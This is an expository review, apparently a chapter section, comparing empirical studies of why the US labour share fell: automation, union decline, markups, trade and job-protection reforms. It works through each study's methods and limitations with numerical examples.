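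## Statistical studies that separate the two causes

Jacobo infers automation and worker power from a model fitted to profits and capital. Other researchers have looked for patterns in the data that only one cause should produce, or compared industries where unions declined at different speeds. Several researchers name automation as the main cause of the falling labour share, and one names the decline of unions. Imports or markups also matter in most of the results.

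### Telling causes apart by direction

*The Decline of the Labor Share* (Bergholt, Furlanetto and Maffei-Faccioli, 2020) compares automation, markups, worker power and cheaper investment goods as explanations for the decline. It uses quarterly US data from 1983 to 2018 on output, hourly pay, hours worked and corporate profits after tax.

They first solve a theoretical model of the economy 10,000 times under different assumptions, with elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 1.5. They then record which way wages, profits and the other series move in nearly every case. The table gives these directions four years after each change. All four changes are shown in the direction that raises output, so the markup column describes a fall in markups. A rise would reverse the signs.

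| | Weaker worker power | More automation | Lower markups | Cheaper investment goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| Hourly pay | Down | Down | Up | Up |
| Hours worked | Up | Down | Not used | Not used |
| Profits | Not used | Not used | Down | Up |

Weaker worker power and automation both reduce pay. But firms hire more people when labour becomes cheaper, and fewer when machines take over the work. If output turns out higher than past data would predict while pay and hours turn out lower, Bergholt and colleagues count the difference as automation. They put no restriction on the labour share, which they calculate afterwards from percentage changes:

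change in labour share = change in hourly pay + change in hours − change in output

Suppose output rises by 1% and hourly pay falls by 0.5%. If hours fall by 0.3%, the labour share drops by 1.8% of its level. If hours rise by 0.8%, it drops by only 0.7%. Automation raises output and lowers both hourly pay and hours. All three changes reduce the labour share, so automation can explain a large fall more easily than the other causes can.

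Bergholt and colleagues find that automation accounts for at least half of the variation in the labour share over horizons of up to ten years, and for more than 80% in the short run. Markups account for most of the rest at longer horizons. Worker power has some effect in the short run but almost none later, and cheaper investment goods have little effect at any horizon.

These percentages measure how much each cause contributed to fluctuations in the labour share, not to its decline. A cause that raised the share by three points and later lowered it by three would explain plenty of variation but none of the decline. Bergholt and colleagues give no percentages for the decline, but they attribute most of the fall before the financial crisis to automation and find that rising markups became increasingly important after 2009.

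When workers lose power, the labour share falls at first and then gradually recovers, much as Blanchard and Giavazzi's model predicts. The long-run estimate is too imprecise to rule out a lasting effect in either direction. Changes in worker power are also the main influence on hours worked, although the estimated changes in worker power also include anything else that makes people willing to work for less, such as demographic change. Cheaper investment goods raise the labour share in most of the estimates, which implies an elasticity of substitution below 1.

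Automation and markups remained the main causes when Bergholt and colleagues used employees' pay alone, nonfinancial corporations, manufacturing, or yearly figures from 1948 onward that treat software under the old accounting rules. When they forced the elasticity to be above 1, markups explained about half of the variation at ten years. Adding a separate category for superstar firms made little difference.

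It is less clear that the disturbances they call automation really are automation. They acknowledge that offshoring could also raise output while lowering pay and hours. When they add investment to the data, it does not respond to these disturbances. This is a serious problem because large-scale automation requires more machines. The lack of an investment response fits offshoring at least as well.

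Part of what Bergholt and colleagues attribute to markups after 2009 could instead be employers' power over workers. Where employers have power to set wages, a lower minimum wage can reduce employment and output as well as pay. Bergholt and colleagues expect their method to mistake such a change for one in investment technology. But if profits also rise, as seems likely, the variables move in the same directions as they would after a rise in markups.

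A slow, steady loss of union members is also hard to detect with a method that relies on unpredicted movements. However, the model could have forecast little of the labour share's decline at the start. The starting date is a bigger limitation. Profits had already begun to recover by 1983, so these data cannot show what ended the profit squeeze.

### Industries that lost their unions

The sociologist Tali Kristal compared industries instead of using national totals. *How the Decline of American Unions Has Boosted Corporate Profits* (Kristal 2013) reports that labour's share of private-sector income was about 64% in 1979 and had fallen by six percentage points by 2007. If the share had stayed at its 1979 level, workers would have received about $600 billion more in 2007, or $5,000 each.

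According to the study's press release, *Labor union decline, not computerization, main cause of rising corporate profits* (2013), the data cover 43 private non-farm industries and 451 narrower manufacturing industries from 1969 to 2007. Labour's share fell most in manufacturing, transport and, to a lesser extent, construction, where unions had once been strong. In trade, finance and services it stayed steady or rose slightly.

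Kristal argues that computers alone cannot explain why labour's share fell in only some industries, because every industry bought them. Using regressions, Kristal identifies union decline as the main cause, with smaller contributions from unemployment and imports from less-developed countries. Investment in computers lowered labour's share only in industries where unions had declined significantly.

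This comparison assumes that, apart from the influences Kristal measured, labour's share would have moved the same way in the industries that lost their unions as in the others. That is doubtful because, although computers spread everywhere, industrial robots went mainly to factories, where unions also had the most members to lose. The results are good evidence that computers do not always lower labour's share where firms install them, but weaker evidence that machines taking over production work do not lower it.

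Unlike Elsby and colleagues, Kristal still found a link between unions and labour's share after accounting for imports. This may be partly because Kristal's data begin in 1969, when unions had much further to decline than in 1987, when Elsby and colleagues' industry comparison starts.

Kristal also describes the division of income as a zero-sum game in which whatever workers lose becomes profit. But Elsby and colleagues found that rent, interest and depreciation had gained far more than profits by 2010–12. The regressions explain the fall in workers' share better than they explain who received the income workers lost.

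In Kristal's account, much of the effect of computers on the labour share came through weakening unions, for example when automation eliminated unionised factory jobs. How much of the share's decline one attributes to technology therefore depends on whether one counts this indirect effect as part of technology's effect.

Suppose labour's share in an industry falls by five points, with new machines directly causing one point of the fall and the loss of union members causing four. If the machines also caused half of the membership loss, technology accounts for three points in total and everything else for two. A regression that includes both machines and unions would still attribute one point to machines and four to unions. Both counts are correct, because the regression shows what would have happened if unions had kept their members despite the new machines, while the other calculation shows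 what would have happened without the machines.

### What a worker loses with a job

Union density leaves out many things that affect bargaining, including unemployment benefits and the chance of finding other work. Cauvel and Pacitti (2021), in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, use a broader measure, the income that a worker would lose over the year after losing a job:

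cost of job loss = old pay − (part of the year unemployed × income while unemployed + rest of the year × pay in the next job)

Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week. If she lost her job, she would spend 13 weeks finding another, collect $400 a week in benefits until then, and earn $900 a week afterwards. Over the following year, her cost of job loss would average 1,000 − (0.25 × 400 + 0.75 × 900), or $225 a week. If the search took 26 weeks, the cost would be $350 a week. Workers who stand to lose more are less able to risk their jobs by demanding a raise.

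Cauvel and Pacitti find that, in yearly data for 1960 to 2016, a 1% higher cost of job loss is associated with a 0.11% lower labour share in the long run, or 0.07% lower when they control for government spending and interest-rate policy. By these estimates, doubling the cost of job loss would lower a 64% labour share by about three to five percentage points. They also try the number of large strikes as an alternative measure of worker power, but it predicts the labour share less well.

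These figures measure the effect of worker power only if nothing else moved both series, which is a strong assumption over 56 years in which technology, trade and industry all changed. The regressions also include a linear trend, which is statistically significant once the policy controls are added, so the cost of job loss does not explain the whole decline.

The cost of job loss is an ambiguous measure of worker power. If a union wins the worker in the example a raise to $1,100 and nothing else changes, the cost of job loss rises from $225 to $325. By Cauvel and Pacitti's measure, the worker has become weaker. Stansbury and Summers would draw the opposite conclusion because they treat pay above what workers could earn elsewhere as a sign of power. In the bargaining formula, a wide gap between the wage and the outside option can come from a strong union or a poor outside option. The cost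 of job loss is a good guide to power only when the outside option is what changed.

To explain why the cost of job loss rose, Cauvel and Pacitti then combine five trends into an index of structural change: shrinking manufacturing employment, growing trade, higher payouts to shareholders, rising markups and more capital per worker. In the long run, a 1% rise in the index goes with a 0.47% higher cost of job loss. This result is no longer statistically significant when they measure the cost as a percentage of pay or leave out the policy controls.

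The finding about recessions is more robust. A one-point drop in economic growth raised the cost of job loss by about 6% at the index's average level in the 1960s, and by about 38% at its 2000–16 level. Workers therefore seem to lose more bargaining power in a slump than they used to.

The index includes capital per worker, so it cannot separate technology from institutions. Cauvel and Pacitti do not try to separate the two, because they think all these changes lower the labour share mainly by weakening workers' bargaining power. But in the task models, automation lowers the labour share even where firms pay the going wage and nobody bargains. Cauvel and Pacitti's results support the view that workers' outside options matter, but do not show that automation lowers the labour share only by weakening those options.

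### Routine jobs, imports and unions across states

Abdih and Danninger's *What Explains the Decline of the U.S. Labor Share of Income?* (2017) compares the same industries in different states between 2001 and 2014. In their data, the labour share fell by about 3.5 percentage points nationally, by more than eight in Nebraska, Oregon and Oklahoma, and by only 0.2 in New Hampshire and Maine.

To measure exposure to automation, Abdih and Danninger use a government database that describes the tasks in more than 960 occupations. They score each occupation by how routine it is, based on features such as repetitive motions and a pace set by machines. Tyre builders and telephone operators score high, while teachers and therapists score low. An industry's score in a state depends on the mix of occupations it employs there.

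Most of the decline in labour's share took place within industries and states. Routine work accounts for 44 to 57% of that part, depending on the specification. Imported inputs account for 21 to 33% and competition from imported goods for 16 to 21%, so the two kinds of trade together explain nearly as much as routine work. Falling unionisation has a smaller but statistically significant effect.

The score measures how easily machines could take over an industry's work, not whether they did. Routine factory work is also easy to move abroad, but Abdih and Danninger's separate measure of offshoring instead gives high scores to jobs that require neither personal contact nor presence at a particular site, such as proofreading and financial analysis. Some factory jobs that went overseas may therefore count as automated.

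Their measure of imported inputs has a more basic flaw. They had only national figures for each industry, so they multiplied these by each state's share of the industry's output. Suppose manufacturers nationwide import inputs worth 10% of their output. A state with a tenth of the country's manufacturing gets 1%, and one with a hundredth gets 0.1%, even if their factories are identical. The measure partly reflects the size of a state's industry, so the percentage for imported inputs deserves little confidence.

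The small role of unions is unsurprising for these years, because few industries had much union membership left to lose.

### Automation aimed at well-paid jobs

Acemoglu's objection to Stansbury and Summers was that automation can destroy labour rents, the pay workers receive above the value of their next best option. Firms save most by automating jobs that pay such rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) later estimated that automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than their next best option, such as $27 an hour for someone whose alternative was worth $20.

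The loss of this extra pay accounts for a fifth of the fall in relative wages among the groups most exposed to automation. The result holds when Acemoglu and Restrepo allow for minimum wages and for extra pay that compensates for unpleasant work. It supports the objection that workers lost some of their rents because of machines rather than changes in the law. But it concerns the wages of some workers relative to others, so it does not show how much of the labour share's decline happened this way.

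*A decomposition of the labor share decline in the US business sector* (Bazot and Guerreiro, 2025) uses a simple calibrated model to divide the fall in the labour share over the past three decades into four parts: machines taking over tasks, changes in labour rents, changes in capital rents, and ordinary substitution between labour and capital. It attributes the fall mainly to the loss of tasks and a shift of rents from workers to owners. Ordinary substitution has no lasting effect, which is further evidence against the theory that cheaper machines alone lowered the share.

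Automation and bargaining could plausibly both matter. But the estimated size of capital rents depends on the assumed normal return, as in Barkai's estimates, and higher markups could also shift rents to owners.

An earlier model, from Guimarães and Gil's *Explaining the labor share* (2019; journal version 2022), gives labour institutions almost no role. Each new firm chooses between a technology that uses only machines and one that needs a worker. Firms that hire must search for a worker and bargain over the wage. Guimarães and Gil fit the model to the growth of US output and wages in 1967–87 and 1987–2007, then check what it implies for the labour share and employment.

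In Guimarães and Gil's model, faster progress in the automated technology after 1987 reproduces the fall in the labour share almost exactly, but employment grows slightly too much. If they instead change worker power or job turnover, the labour share either rises, or falls only alongside changes that did not happen, such as a huge increase in the rate at which people move in and out of jobs.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that already matches pay and output will get the labour share right whenever it gets employment roughly right. The failure of the institutional versions is more informative, but the comparison covers only technology and labour institutions, so it does not show whether imports or rising markups could have had the same effect.

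### The test of other rich countries

Firms in Germany, France and Japan can buy the same robots and software as American firms, but these countries have different labour institutions. If technology were enough to explain the American decline, labour shares should have fallen there too.

Karabarbounis and Neiman found in 2014 that labour's share of corporate income had fallen in 42 of the 59 countries for which they had at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. The global share fell by about five percentage points.

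Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton challenged this finding in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-housing) Labor Share* (2020). Studying only corporations avoids the problems of self-employment and housing in the United States, but many other countries' accounts include some self-employed people and a large amount of housing in the corporate sector.

Housing can create a misleading decline in the labour share because it earns rent while employing hardly anyone. Suppose companies outside housing produce 1,000 and pay workers 650, a labour share of 65%. Housing companies produce another 50 and pay workers 5, which lowers the combined share to 62.4%. If rents rise until housing output is worth 110 and housing pay stays at 5, the combined share drops to 59.0%, although nothing has changed at any other company.

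Gutiérrez and Piton remove housing and self-employment from the measured labour share. Bergholt and colleagues summarise the result as relatively stable labour shares in the major economies other than the United States. Grossman and Oberfield also describe the global decline as controversial. The dispute continues, because Karabarbounis, using data up to 2022, again reports falling labour shares in other countries as well as in the United States. Gutiérrez and Piton's correction is persuasive for comparisons between countries, because it makes the accounts measure the same thing.

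If the labour share held up better in Western Europe than in the United States, technology that every rich country shares cannot have caused the American decline by itself. Western Europe added about 1.6 industrial robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, compared with one in the United States, so a lack of robots does not explain Europe's better record. Stronger labour institutions might, since collective agreements cover most employees in France and Italy but only about 12% in the United States.

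Britain does not fit this explanation well. Union density there fell from about half of employees in 1979 to less than a quarter in 2019, a larger drop in percentage points than in the United States. Yet the United States is the exception in Gutiérrez and Piton's corrected figures. Union decline therefore does not always lower the labour share permanently, and something else must have been different in the United States. Gutiérrez's work with Philippon suggests weaker competition policy, though the comparison between countries cannot establish that.

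The measured change in the labour share also depends on the starting date. In France, the share rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s, so a series that begins around 1980 shows the fall but omits the earlier rise that it partly reversed.

In *Employment Protection Deregulation and Labor Shares in Advanced Economies* (2018), Gabriele Ciminelli, Romain Duval and Davide Furceri identified major reforms to the rules on dismissing regular employees in 26 advanced economies between 1970 and 2015, then traced the labour share in the years after each reform. They found that it fell after governments made dismissal easier, and they estimate that such reforms account for about 15% of its average decline in these countries.

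Governments often loosen job protection during a crisis, when the labour share may be about to change anyway. Ciminelli and colleagues therefore also compared industries within each country. Dismissal rules should matter most in industries that frequently need to adjust their workforce, and the labour share did fall more in those industries. This makes it more likely that the reforms caused the fall, although comparing industries misses any effect on wages throughout the country.

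Ciminelli and colleagues' result is the opposite of the long-run effect in Caballero and Hammour's model, where stronger job protection eventually lowers the labour share because firms switch to equipment that needs fewer workers. Both could be right if that switch takes longer than the period the study covered. Neither explains much about the United States, which had little job protection to remove because employers could already dismiss most workers without giving a reason.

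### Why the studies disagree

The studies of the United States cover different years and compare different things.

| Study | Years | What it compares | Main cause of the decline | Role of worker power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kristal | 1969–2007 | Industries | Union decline | Main cause, partly a result of computers |
| Cauvel and Pacitti | 1960–2016 | The national economy over time | Higher cost of job loss | The channel for all other causes |
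| Bergholt and colleagues | 1983–2018 | The national economy over time | Automation, then markups | Brief effect |
| Guimarães and Gil | 1967–2007 | A model and national data | Automation | Almost none |
| Abdih and Danninger | 2001–14 | Industries within states | Automation of routine work, then trade | Small |
| Bazot and Guerreiro | Past three decades | A model and business-sector data | Lost tasks and a shift of rents to owners | Part of the shift in rents |

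Much of the disagreement about unions arises because the studies cover different periods. Kristal's data include the years when unions lost most of their members. Abdih and Danninger's data begin after those years, so they contain less union decline that could explain changes in the labour share.

The two studies also describe declines that start at different times. Kristal's labour share falls from 1979, about when unions began to lose members quickly, while Abdih and Danninger's shows no clear long-term trend until the early 2000s. Explaining Kristal's figures therefore requires a cause that was already at work in the 1980s, whereas explaining Abdih and Danninger's requires one that appeared or grew stronger around 2000. The choice of measure matters less within a single method, since Bergholt and colleagues got similar results with several measures of the labour share.

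Results also depend on whether a study looks at industries or individual factories. Kristal finds that labour shares fell in manufacturing industries that lost their unions, which suggests that employers paid workers a smaller share of what they produced. But *The micro-level anatomy of the labor share decline* finds that the typical factory's labour share rose, which is hard to explain by a general loss of bargaining power. Union decline may still have made it easier for production to move to factories with falling labour shares.

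National data avoid the problem of adding up factories or industries, but they cover only one history, and researchers have to decide how to label its events. Cauvel and Pacitti describe another national study over time, by Ivan Mendieta-Muñoz and colleagues, that sorts disturbances into productivity, demand and wages. The study finds that negative wage disturbances were the main cause of the falling labour share from 1985 to 2018, and attributes them to changes in labour institutions. Bergholt and colleagues studied almost the same years and concluded that the main cause was automation. The two studies may disagree partly because they label events differently. An invention that lowers pay counts as automation in Bergholt's study but could count as a wage disturbance in Mendieta-Muñoz's.

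Grossman and Oberfield suspect that selective research and publication make the problem worse. Many changes push the labour share up or down at the same time, but after a well-known decline, researchers and journals may pay more attention to the ones that push it down. The estimated causes can then add up to more than the whole decline even if each estimate is sound. Grossman and Oberfield also note that many studies measure immediate causes, several of which may have the same origin. For example, a new machine can lead to the closure of a unionised factory, help a large competitor grow and reduce the number of routine jobs. Separate studies could attribute the resulting fall in the labour share to union decline, to markups and to automation.
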